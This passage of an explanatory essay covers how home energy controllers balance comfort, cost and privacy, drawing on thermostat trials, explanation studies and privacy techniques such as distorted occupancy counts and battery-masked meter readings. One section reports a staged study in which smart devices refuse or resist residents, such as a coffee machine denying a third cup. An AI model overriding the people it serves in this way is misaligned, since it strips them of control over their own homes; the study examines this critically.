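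A comfort-to-savings slider shows a position between two labels. Moving it changes a weight in the controller, so the effect depends on that day's prices and weather. Suppose a slider from 0 to 100 sets the value of a degree-hour in cents. If the household in the hot-hour example, which has ruled out presence records, moves it from 20 to 50, the controller uses a value of 50 cents per degree-hour instead of 20.

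| Price per kWh | Slider at 20 | Slider at 50 | Extra cost of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 24 °C for 60 cents | 24 °C for 60 cents | None |
| 40 cents | 26 °C for 60 cents | 24 °C for $1.20 | 60 cents |
| 80 cents | 26 °C for $1.20 | 26 °C for $1.20 | None |

The same move does nothing at the lowest and highest prices but doubles what the resident pays at the middle price, and she can't tell from the scale which will happen.

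A home AI system can show the trade-off as a menu of plans, such as "24 °C for $1.20" and "26 °C for 60 cents". When a resident picks one, the controller can either carry it out once or infer how much she values comfort relative to savings and apply that on later days. She needs to know which it will do, because choosing 24 °C for a party could otherwise raise her bills all summer. A menu can also mislead if it lists only price and temperature. Cooling just the occupied rooms for 72 cents then looks like a bargain, because the menu omits the hour of presence records that the plan involves.

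A hard limit shows the resident a boundary and restricts the settings the controller can choose. Nesta's *Automating heat pump flexibility* describes a pilot in early 2023 with 12 customers of the energy supplier Octopus, who stated in advance how warm or cold their thermostat could be at different times of day. Nesta, a British innovation charity, used their answers to personalise its remote control of their heating. A resident who allows 18 to 22 °C may expect about 20 °C on most evenings, but a controller that minimises cost within those limits will keep the home close to 18 °C whenever heat is expensive.

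HeatDial, a research system for homes with electric heat pumps, also works within temperature limits that the household sets. Jensen, Kjeldskov and Skov found that shifting electricity use lowered the price eight households paid by 6.8% to 16.9%, but that the design conflicted with how people used their heating. An earlier six-month study of five families, *HeatDial* (2016), found that the system helped them notice and act on chances to save, but that they needed more feedback than the limits gave them about what it would do next.

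A temporary exception overrides the stored preferences for a set time without changing them. Mennicken, Vermeulen and Huang argue in *From Today's Augmented Houses to Tomorrow's Smart Homes* that an ideal smart home would support the way of life its residents have chosen and still cope with "irrational" departures from it. Residents see a button or a countdown but may not know what the controller will do when the time runs out.

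An off switch can stop the heating, the automation or the data collection, so its label should specify which. Turning off automatic scheduling may leave the motion sensor recording, and turning off the whole thermostat in January may also turn off the minimum temperature that protects a frail parent. If only the automation stops, the device can keep its last setpoint and any temperature limit set for health reasons, and work like an ordinary thermostat.

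### Three thermostats in 30 homes

*It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016) compared three heating controls in 30 British households over four weeks. The price of heating changed every half hour, between 5p and 35p, based on past British electricity market prices. To make the prices matter, the researchers gave each household an account of £100, deducted its heating costs every day and let it keep whatever was left at the end.

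Ten households got a manual design with four sliders, each setting the temperature for one range of prices. The sliders were marked in degrees, so a household could see that it had chosen, say, 21 °C when heat was cheap and 18 °C when it was expensive. The software kept the four settings on a straight line, so moving one slider also moved others. One woman only ever moved the first slider, so she could make her home warmer or cooler at every price but couldn't change how strongly it responded to prices. She said she would have preferred to set the sliders separately.

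The other two designs learned the settings. In the direct version, each press of the plus or minus button updated the software's estimate of what the resident wanted at that price, and the thermostat moved to the new estimate. The software treated each press as uncertain evidence, so one woman had to press four times to move the temperature by half a degree. In the indirect version, the thermostat went straight to the temperature the resident chose, held it for an hour, and then switched to the learned temperature for the price at that time.

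The researchers found no significant differences between the designs in how people used them, what temperatures they set or how much they saved. But each design was tested in a separate group of only ten homes, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Households with the manual design changed the temperature from the main screen 36.7 times on average, compared with 13.3 for direct learning, but the number varied widely within the manual group (standard deviation 52.8).

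In interviews with 26 of the households, most people with a learning thermostat who had thought about it understood that it linked their temperatures to prices. Others believed it was learning the times of day when they wanted heat. This mistake was more common with the indirect design. Two computer science students made it, while an antiques dealer with the direct design described the learning correctly. Most users of the indirect design also thought the home would return to its previous temperature after the hour. The indirect buttons were easier to use because they hid the learning, but hiding it probably made the thermostat harder to understand.

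All three designs had a boost button that turned on the heating for an hour without affecting what the software learned. Many people used it as intended, on unusually cold mornings. Some also pressed it when heat was cheap, so an apparent exception could be a response to price, which the sliders might have handled.

One of the most popular features was an estimate of 30-day heating costs, which changed as people tried different settings. They could see what a warmer evening would cost before choosing it, and one man checked the estimate every day. The same display would solve much of the problem with a 0-to-100 slider, if the estimate is reasonably accurate.

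People in the trial were mostly happy to let the thermostat respond to prices, as long as they could override it. They had volunteered and were spending the researchers' money, so they may have been more forgiving than paying customers. Two still complained that the temperature was sometimes wrong, because the software set it by price alone. One came home to an overheated house, presumably because heat was cheap that day.

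### Whether explanations help

In *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024), 128 people judged a week's schedule for a home battery, a car and three other appliances. About half saw only the recommended schedule. The others could ask "what if" questions by adding a requirement, such as running the dishwasher on a particular morning. The software then showed the new schedule beside the old one, along with how many pence the change would add to the bill.

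Each person judged schedules for two fictional residents, Alice, who works office hours, and Bob, who works nights. On a seven-point scale, the comparisons raised average satisfaction from 5.34 to 5.72 for Alice's schedule and from 5.02 to 5.63 for Bob's. Ratings of how easy the schedules were to understand also rose, but neither increase was statistically significant.

Satisfaction may have risen partly because the answers always supported the software's recommendation. The software recommended the cheapest schedule it could find, and adding a requirement can't make that schedule cheaper. Each answer therefore confirmed that the software had been right about cost, but didn't show whether the laundry would be ready when Bob needed it. The software took almost two minutes on average to answer a question, and people who could ask questions spent a median of 55 minutes on the study, compared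 with 15 for the others.

*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compared two ways to explain why an automated device did something unexpected. A causal explanation gives the reason, such as that the air conditioning is on because it is sunny and the windows are closed. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result. The researchers showed six scenes to 17 people recruited through personal contacts and asked them to rank the two explanations and having no explanation.

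Participants had no overall preference between causal and counterfactual explanations, but they generally ranked "no explanation" last. They found the causal wording much clearer (an average rating of 4.24 against 2.94) and the content of both about equally useful (3.53 against 3.65). They tended to prefer causal explanations when in a hurry and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change the device's behavior. The study had few participants, so these preferences are only a first indication.

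One of the paper's examples shows how an explanation can be correct but useless. Alice wants to sit in a dark living room, but a rule has turned the lamp on because it is after 5 pm. The software looks for the smallest change in circumstances that would have kept the lamp off. It can't change the time or the weather, so it explains that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. Alice wants to be in the room, so she needs to know which rule turned on the lamp and how to suspend it for the evening, but the method searches only for changes in the conditions, not the rules.

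A counterfactual may be more informative if it gives a range. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested this with software that estimated house prices. Of the explanations tested, only those that gave a range of values improved both people's understanding of the software and their demonstrated trust in it, compared with a control group. A thermostat could give the range of electricity prices at which it would have kept the room at 24 °C, which would also help the resident predict tomorrow's setting.

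Better evidence may come from larger studies in simulated homes. *V-SHiNE* (Sadeghi, Scholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual home that people explore in a web browser. If a visitor tries to switch off a heater and fails, the system can explain that the room is below 15 °C and, if asked, add that a window is open on a cold day. The researchers have used it in a study with 159 people, but the paper doesn't report whether the explanations helped participants.

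### Eight hours of staged conflict

Residents in the British heating trial could always override their thermostat. Cila and colleagues explored what it might be like when a device resists. Two design researchers and a philosopher guided four professional actors through a session of about eight hours. The actors played both the resident and the devices in six short situations, with a real smart radiator valve, a real security camera and ordinary objects such as a coffee maker as props. They improvised each situation several times with different reactions and discussed every scene afterwards. Three of the researchers then analysed the transcript separately and combined their findings.

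In one scene, a resident had set her coffee machine to a limit of two cups a day. On a snowy day in April she asked for a third. The machine refused and could only repeat that she had programmed it for two, and she had no way to tell it that this day was an exception. The actor playing her became very upset, and said later that being unable to negotiate had bothered her more than going without coffee.

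When one actor persuaded the machine to make another cup, the smartwatch began to beep because her heart rate had risen. "You win one battle, and another starts immediately", she said. Both devices were serving the resident's own health goals, yet she felt she was fighting them. Actors who played the resident often tried first to switch the devices off, and some threw things or stormed out of the room.

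Negotiation didn't solve everything either. One actor moved the flowerpot twice to find a sunny spot and left the curtain partly open for the security camera. The compromise partly met every device's goal, but he had spent the scene working for the devices. He shouted "this is MY home!" and said afterwards that it no longer felt like his. In another scene, while the resident was out, the thermostat and the flowerpot opened and closed a curtain until it broke.

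The group agreed that the resident should always have the final say. They thought people might accept more resistance from a high-stakes device, such as an insulin pump, than from a coffee machine. The actor playing the thermostat also suggested a compromise similar to the boost button, where the device would do what the resident asked for an hour and then return to its own setting.

Enactment can reveal a problem nobody had thought to ask about, but not how common it is. Cila and colleagues wrote the situations to provoke conflict, and actors are trained to make conflict vivid. A person playing a coffee machine can plead and make excuses, so the resident ends up arguing with a person. Cila and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and also that one day is too short to show how people adapt to a device over months. They left out conflicts between residents.

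The field trial is consistent with the coffee scene, since people who could press a boost button mostly felt in control of their heating. But none of the trial's thermostats refused a request, so it can't confirm that being refused made the actors angry.

### From value transparency to one useful explanation

Cila and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for value transparency instead of assuming that a product can match its owner's values. Residents' values conflict, and may be on a par, so no product can match all of them at once. Makers may also add aims of their own, such as collecting data they can sell. A transparent product would show, before purchase and after installation, which values its designers considered and how well it achieves them.

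Buyers need to know which value the system will sacrifice when comfort, savings and privacy conflict. A list of values doesn't tell them this, and almost any maker could print the same three on the box. Xcel's enrolment page, for instance, could have stated next to its opt-out promise that the grid takes priority in an emergency. Cila and colleagues proposed value transparency but didn't test whether it helps residents, and a ranking can be hard to grasp until it affects a particular evening.

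An explanation of one decision can make the ranking concrete. Suppose a controller values a degree-hour at 20 cents because the maker chose that figure, and it lets the home reach 26 °C during the hot hour. It could show the resident this message:

> From 5 to 6 pm your home will reach 26 °C instead of the 24 °C you asked for, which saves about 60 cents. On an afternoon this hot, the same thing happens whenever electricity costs more than about 27 cents per kWh. The balance between comfort and saving is still the maker's original setting. You can keep 24 °C today, or change the balance for every day.

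The message includes the goal served (a lower bill) and the goal given up (comfort), with an amount for each. At the 27-cent price, saving 1.5 kWh is worth about 40 cents, the value the controller assigns to two degree-hours. Residents can use that price to predict what the controller will do on other hot days.

The sentence about the maker's setting matters most. Many apps would say the decision was "based on your preferences", which would be false here and would discourage her from questioning the decision. If another resident had set the balance, the message could refer to a household setting without naming anyone, since a controlling partner could misuse the name.

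The last sentence distinguishes an exception from a lasting change, which the indirect thermostat did not make clear. It also states the cost of reversing the decision as plainly as the saving, which matters because a personalised explanation can persuade residents as well as inform them.

### How much choosing a household has to do

More control can mean more housework. If the controller sent that message before each of 120 hot hours in a summer, and the resident took 30 seconds to read and answer it, she would spend an hour on decisions worth about 60 cents each. In many homes one person would do most of this work, as the Taiwanese mothers did when they adjusted their husbands' schedules.

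Designers have long disagreed about how much effort technology should require of people. *Visions, Values, and Videos* (Nilsson, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the computer scientist Mark Weiser's vision of "calm" computers that work in the background with Yvonne Rogers' call for technology that helps people do more themselves. Automation can save effort. In *How home automation reshapes household time use and energy demand*, ten British households with automated floor cleaning spent 45% less time cleaning floors by hand, although their floors were cleaned 32% more often.

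Residents can make most of these choices once, which is the best reply to the objection. In the trial by Alan and colleagues, several people found by trial and error the lowest temperature they would accept, then left the sliders alone. One woman discovered her limit when the house felt so cold that she thought the heating had broken. She found that the price had reached 35p and raised the lowest setting.

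A more recent British trial supports the same conclusion. Nesta's *The future of heat* reports that from January to April 2025, automatic control moved about 30% of participants' heating demand out of the weekday peak between 4 and 7 pm. Manual overrides were rare, at 1–2%, and 60% of participants reported no difference in comfort. Overrides might have been rare because people didn't know they could intervene, as with some students in Delaware, but 88% were also satisfied with their indoor temperature. The result applies to moving heat by a few hours, and people may want to intervene more often when a controller makes the home noticeably colder.

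Setting a preference once works less well for people whose days vary. Over four weeks, the households that Alan and colleagues studied changed their heating schedules an average of 18 to 48 times, depending on the design. A retired woman who lived with two other adults said any of them might go out at the last minute. Her household may have valued warmth the same amount all month, but the controller still needed information about when to heat.

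A controller can store the balance between comfort and cost for months while keeping the schedule and boost button easy to access. It should ask residents to review that balance when something relevant changes, such as the tariff, the season or who lives in the home. If they have set a daily spending threshold, it could also ask them before a day that is expected to exceed it.

How often a system should ask residents may depend on how much discomfort they will accept for a given saving. Brown, Myers and Shaffer (2026) have registered a field experiment, *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Willingness to Accept Discomfort*, that should provide evidence on this. It runs until June 2027 and randomly varies the features of high-price events in homes with smart thermostats.

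Some settings should not expire in the way the researchers in Taiwan suggested for defaults. If a family forgets to renew its preference for 21 °C, the home may be a little too cool until someone notices, but if the minimum temperature for a frail grandmother's bedroom lapses, she could become ill. The controller can prompt the family to review that minimum, but should keep it in force until someone responds.

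## How to keep control adjustable with less personal data

A resident can adjust the balance between comfort and cost without the controller keeping any history. If she sets the value of avoiding one degree-hour of discomfort at 30 cents, the controller has to store only that number. It does need records to learn the number from her behaviour, to explain an earlier decision or to prove who changed a setting. Those records can show the company that holds them, and the people she lives with, when she was home.

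A home controller needs different records to learn a resident's preferences, explain its decisions and prove what happened. Learning requires the resident's choices and what the alternatives would have cost. Explaining a decision requires the rule the controller followed and the price at the time. Only proof requires a name and an exact time, so a system that keeps one detailed log for all three purposes collects more than it needs for learning and explaining.

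### Blurring head counts before storage

Jia and colleagues designed a way to distort occupancy readings before a building stores or sends them:

1. A sensor counts the people in each room.
2. Software looks up the count in a table of probabilities and randomly draws the number to report. If two people are present, for example, it might report two 70% of the time, and one or three 15% of the time each.
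3. The heating and cooling controller receives only the reported number. It plans two hours ahead and revises the plan every 15 minutes.

The difficult part is choosing the probabilities. The software solves this problem:

Minimise Σ I(Yₙ; Vₙ), with expected extra cost ≤ Δ

Yₙ is the true count in room n, Vₙ is the reported count, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much the report reveals about the true count. The reports depend on people's locations only through the true counts, so reducing this sum also reduces what the reports reveal about who is where. The cost limit, Δ, must hold for every possible true count. A second limit caps the expected temperature error, because a room that is too warm after one period starts the next one too warm.

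Raising Δ increases privacy. As the mutual information approached zero, the insider's accuracy in the office test fell from about 97% to 77%, no better than always guessing "outside the building". The extra running cost generally rose with Δ but stayed well below it, because the limit has to hold for every possible count and real counts vary much less.

A fixed schedule that assumed a full building during working hours revealed nothing about individuals but cost considerably more to run. The optimised distortion also gave a better trade-off than choosing counts at random or imitating an inaccurate sensor, although at low levels of distortion it did little better than the inaccurate sensor.

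The people's movements were real, but the heating and cooling were simulated. The controller kept every room between 24 and 26 °C whether or not anyone was there, and used the head counts only to allow for body heat, at 100 watts a person. A home, by contrast, saves energy mainly by letting the temperature drift in empty rooms, so a false count of zero could leave someone in a cold room.

A home version could avoid this by distorting in one direction only. Suppose a woman who lives alone is home half the time, and lowering the heating while she is out saves 60 cents per absence. The software always reports "occupied" when she is in, and sometimes also when she is out. With these invented figures, the cost limit works like this:

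| Most she will pay per absence | Absences reported as "occupied" | What a report reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 1 bit |
| 15 cents | 25% | 0.55 bits |
| 30 cents | 50% | 0.31 bits |
| 60 cents | All | Nothing |

An "empty" report is always true, so the resident is never left cold, but a burglar who saw one could rely on it. The first 15 cents buys the most privacy. The software must also decide only once per absence whether to report the home as empty. If it chose again at random every five minutes, an "empty" report would soon appear and reveal that she was out.

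### Hiding appliances behind a battery

Distorted head counts don't change what the electricity meter records. Zhang and Mustafa used a home battery to change the meter reading. The reading rises when the battery charges and falls when it discharges, so charging at 2.5 kW for a few minutes can look like a kettle being used.

They built a library of ten real power patterns from appliances such as kettles, toasters and dishwashers, each lasting 5 to 35 minutes. Software decides when to replay one, either by charging or by discharging, within the battery's physical limits. It learned to do this by trial and error, using this reward:

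Reward = λ × privacy gain − (1 − λ) × (electricity cost + battery wear)

The privacy gain is the increase in another program's error when reconstructing the home's original electricity use. The weight λ ranges from 0 (only cost counts) to 1 (only privacy counts). A maker could offer it to residents as a slider, since intermediate values gave a smooth trade-off. But the main experiments used a λ of 1, so the software ignored cost while learning.

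Zhang and Mustafa then tested six load disaggregation methods that the software had not trained against. The average F1 score fell by 79% in the British data, from 0.77 to 0.16 on the main test day, and by 80% in the American data, from 0.49 to 0.10. Random battery activity lowered the British score by only 7%, so imitating appliances works much better than adding noise. The effect was weaker in some homes. In another British house, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.57, so an observer could still tell fairly well which appliances were running.

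These results required a large battery. The main tests used an 8 kWh battery and let up to 8 kWh pass through it each day. The British score fell by 42% with a 4 kWh battery and by 33% with a 2 kWh battery. It fell by 24% when only 2 kWh could pass through the 8 kWh battery each day.

The battery appeared to save money even though the software wasn't optimizing for cost. In the British test, energy costs fell by 1.224 and battery wear cost 0.460, for a net saving of 0.764 in an unspecified currency. The saving came from charging when electricity was cheap and discharging when it was expensive. But the calculation assumes that the battery loses no energy, and it counts any drop in stored charge over the day as a saving, although the household would have to buy that energy back. A household that already owns a battery can find what privacy costs it by also comparing the result with the same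 battery running at a λ of 0.

The method protects residents from anyone who has only the meter data, such as the utility. The battery's own software still reads the home's true electricity use, so the maker could see it if the device sends it out. The tests used fixed inference methods, but an observer who studied the disguised readings for months might learn to recognise the imitations. Zhang and Mustafa leave that to future work. A household may also have to choose between privacy and being paid by a virtual power plant, since the battery can't follow the plant's instructions and imitate a kettle at the same time.

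### What other methods hide, and from whom

It is more common to limit where data goes, how long it is kept or how much detail it contains, since most homes have neither a large battery nor software that distorts head counts.

| Method | Who can still see what | What the household may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Processing inside the home | Residents with access see stored records; outside services see whatever the software sends them | Some accuracy with spoken requests |
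| Short retention | Anyone with access sees recent days | Old evidence and the chance to correct what the software learned |
| Coarser readings | Anyone with access sees broad routines and large loads | The ability to explain brief changes |
| Federated learning | The server receives trained models; the raw data stays in the home, where residents may see it | Some forecasting accuracy |
| Differential privacy | Analysts see approximate totals for many homes | Useful results for one home or a small group |

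An ordinary heating schedule needs so little computing that running it at home should not reduce comfort. Understanding speech locally is harder. *Trail* restricts a local assistant to choosing from the rooms, devices and operations that exist in the home, and lets it decline requests it can't resolve. The assistant was 85.3% accurate in a test with changes to the home and its description, compared with 69.8% for another local model. *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) reports 86.7% accuracy on direct commands. Its assistant also learned from feedback without retraining and applied residents' preferences consistently 88% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a method that adds past preferences to the prompt.

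Those comparisons are between local systems, so they don't show what a household gives up by avoiding the cloud. On general assistant tasks, *OpenJarvis* (2026) found that the best local model scored 80.3%, compared with 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, a cloud model. But that local model, Qwen3.5-122B, is far too large to run in a thermostat. Evidence on speed is mixed. Local systems responded about four times faster than cloud systems in *OpenJarvis*, while *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) found that cloud assistants were somewhat faster but less consistent, responding in about five seconds.

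A maker can also withdraw local processing after people have bought the device. In March 2025, Amazon ended a setting that had let some Echo speakers handle voice requests without sending recordings to its servers. The company said its new generative AI features relied on the cloud's processing power, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*. Owners could still choose not to have recordings saved, but The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) reported that this would disable personalisation.

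Home Assistant is home-control software that people can run on their own hardware. According to Home Assistant's *Recorder*, the software stores its history in the home by default and deletes detailed records after ten days. Owners can also exclude a sensor, such as a presence detector, so its readings never enter the database. Apple's Activity log, which the company can't read, lasts for up to 30 days. The home's owner and residents can see it, but guests can't, according to Apple's *View smart home accessory activity in the Home app*.

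A controller can learn without keeping records for long. In the earlier example of a resident who paid 60 cents for a cooler home, the software updated four probabilities, one for each possible value of a degree-hour. The next update needs only those four numbers and her next choice, so the software can delete the record of the first afternoon. The disadvantage is that if she later points out that her sister made the change, the software no longer has the record it would need to undo the update.

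Storing coarser data works in a similar way. The controller can use a live temperature reading to run the furnace and then save only an hourly summary, with no loss of comfort. According to *Data persistence options*, a thread on Home Assistant's user forum, the software keeps hourly minimums, maximums and averages indefinitely for some sensors, so the ten-day limit does not delete them. These summaries would rarely reveal a five-minute visit to the kitchen, but a year of hourly temperatures could show which weeks the family was on holiday.

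In federated learning, many homes improve a shared model without pooling their readings. *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids* (2025) describes the process. Each home trains a forecasting model on its own data and sends the model to a server. The server combines the models and sends the result back, and the cycle repeats. A trained model can still reveal something about its training data, so some systems add differential privacy.

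The loss of accuracy from federated learning can be small. In *FedCCL* (2025), federated forecasts of power had an average error of 6.59%, compared with 6.24% for a central model that had everyone's data from the start. When the central model received the data gradually, as it would in practice, its error was 6.73%. *HierFedCEA* (2026) tested federated climate control with formal privacy guarantees in 30 simulated greenhouses. The error in controlling the dryness of the air was 0.068 kilopascals, compared with 0.064 with pooled data and 0.142 when each greenhouse learned alone.

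Federated learning may help people less than it helps greenhouses. Hirsch and colleagues found that models of thermal comfort borrowed from similar people did no better than guessing, so sharing those models privately wouldn't help. Federated learning is better suited to forecasting demand or solar output. It can also make limits harder to enforce across homes. In a simulation of a small local grid, *Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination* (2026) found that a central controller with full information almost never broke the grid's limits, while federated controllers broke them more often. A minimum bedroom temperature should therefore stay under the home's own control.

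*Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (2025) cites research suggesting that differential privacy with an ε of 0.5 to 1 can protect people while preserving many patterns in totals across homes. It also warns that the added noise can overwhelm the signal in small groups, which would include a household of two.

Keeping all data at home also has a downside for the public, because without donated records outsiders would find it harder to check a utility's or manufacturer's claims. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* relied on thermostat records donated by ecobee customers to study how households responded to a request to save energy. Its estimate of the response was smaller than the one based on the utility's own gas data.

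### When an explanation reveals the routine

A system that protects its records can still reveal them through its explanations. In *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to forecast hourly electricity use in three British houses and explained the forecasts with SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed. In the evenings, the ordinary model's explanations repeatedly highlighted the kettle, fridge-freezer and television. Anyone who saw them could learn about the household's evenings without seeing its meter data.

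Training the model with differential privacy didn't solve this. In all three houses, its explanations relied on fewer inputs than the ordinary model's did, which Sharma and colleagues treat as a sign of weaker privacy. Differential privacy adds noise during training to protect the training data, but the noise doesn't directly control what an explanation highlights. The average forecasting error rose by 22% in one house and 9% in another, and fell by 24% in the third.

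Sharma and colleagues instead trained the model to spread credit more evenly across its inputs. This made most of their inference attacks less effective. Forecasting error rose by 11% to 12% in two houses and fell by 15% in the third. But a resident who wants to know why tomorrow's bill will be high may learn little from an explanation that gives the kettle, toaster and television similar credit. For a heating decision, a system can leave out the sensitive details and still state the rule exactly.

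*SmartEx* (Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that explains the same event differently to different people. In its example, an office television mutes itself because of a rule Bob set for when a meeting is going on nearby. His colleague Alice sees the rule, who set it and which meeting triggered it. Dana, a visitor, learns only that Bob set a rule and that it has just taken effect. Her explanation leaves out the meeting but still names Bob. A home log needs to give the rule and leave out both the person and the event.

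### A heating log that leaves out who was home

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carol share a home in winter. The heating normally holds 21 °C but drops to 17 °C when nobody is home or electricity costs more than 40 cents per kWh. Ana comes in at 6 pm and finds the living room cold. An ordinary log might show that Ben left at 1:10 pm and Carol returned at 5:40 pm. A more private log would show this:

> The household's saving rule lowered the heating earlier today. The rule applies when nobody is home or electricity costs more than 40 cents per kWh. The living room should reach 21 °C by 6:30 pm. You can switch the rule off for tomorrow or ask the others to change it.

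To produce this message, the controller needs the rule, the current temperature and an estimate of how fast the room warms. It can keep the presence reading in temporary memory and overwrite it when the reading changes. To answer questions about the bill, the log could include a weekly total, such as "The rule saved $3 this week, including about 10 hours when the home was empty." Each resident could keep a private list of their overrides, while the shared log would show only a monthly count.

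The design hides names and times, but Ana can still infer some things. Electricity prices are public, so if the price stayed below 40 cents all day, she knows everyone was out at some point. If the home was empty for 10 of the 40 hours she was at work that week, somebody was home for the other 30. It could have been Ben, Carol or both, and she can't tell which from the log.

If Carol moves out, Ana can work out from the same log that Ben was home for 30 of those 40 hours. The monthly count of overrides and Apple's Activity History have the same weakness. If the count is 12 and Ana made five of the overrides, she knows Ben made seven.

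Removing the totals would help, but Ana could still tell from the temperature that Ben had been out. If she came home to 17 °C when electricity was cheap, she would know he had. If the controller kept the heating on during half of his absences, a warm home would no longer prove that he had been in, but a cold one would still prove that he had been out. Letting the home cool while Ben was in it would hide his absences better, but he would be cold and might turn up the heating, which would suggest that he was there.

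The only complete solution for two people is a heating schedule that ignores whether anyone is home. They can still change the temperatures, the hours and the price limit, but they pay to heat the home when they both happen to be out. If that costs 60 cents an afternoon, they can decide together whether the privacy is worth it. If one partner controls the other, the controlled partner may not be able to agree freely, so the fixed schedule is the safer default.

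Residents also can't use this log to prove who misused the heating. If Ben overheats Ana's bedroom from another city, she needs a record with his name and the time, which the private log leaves out. A wall dial that overrides remote commands would let her turn the heat down immediately, but she still couldn't show anyone else what he had done.
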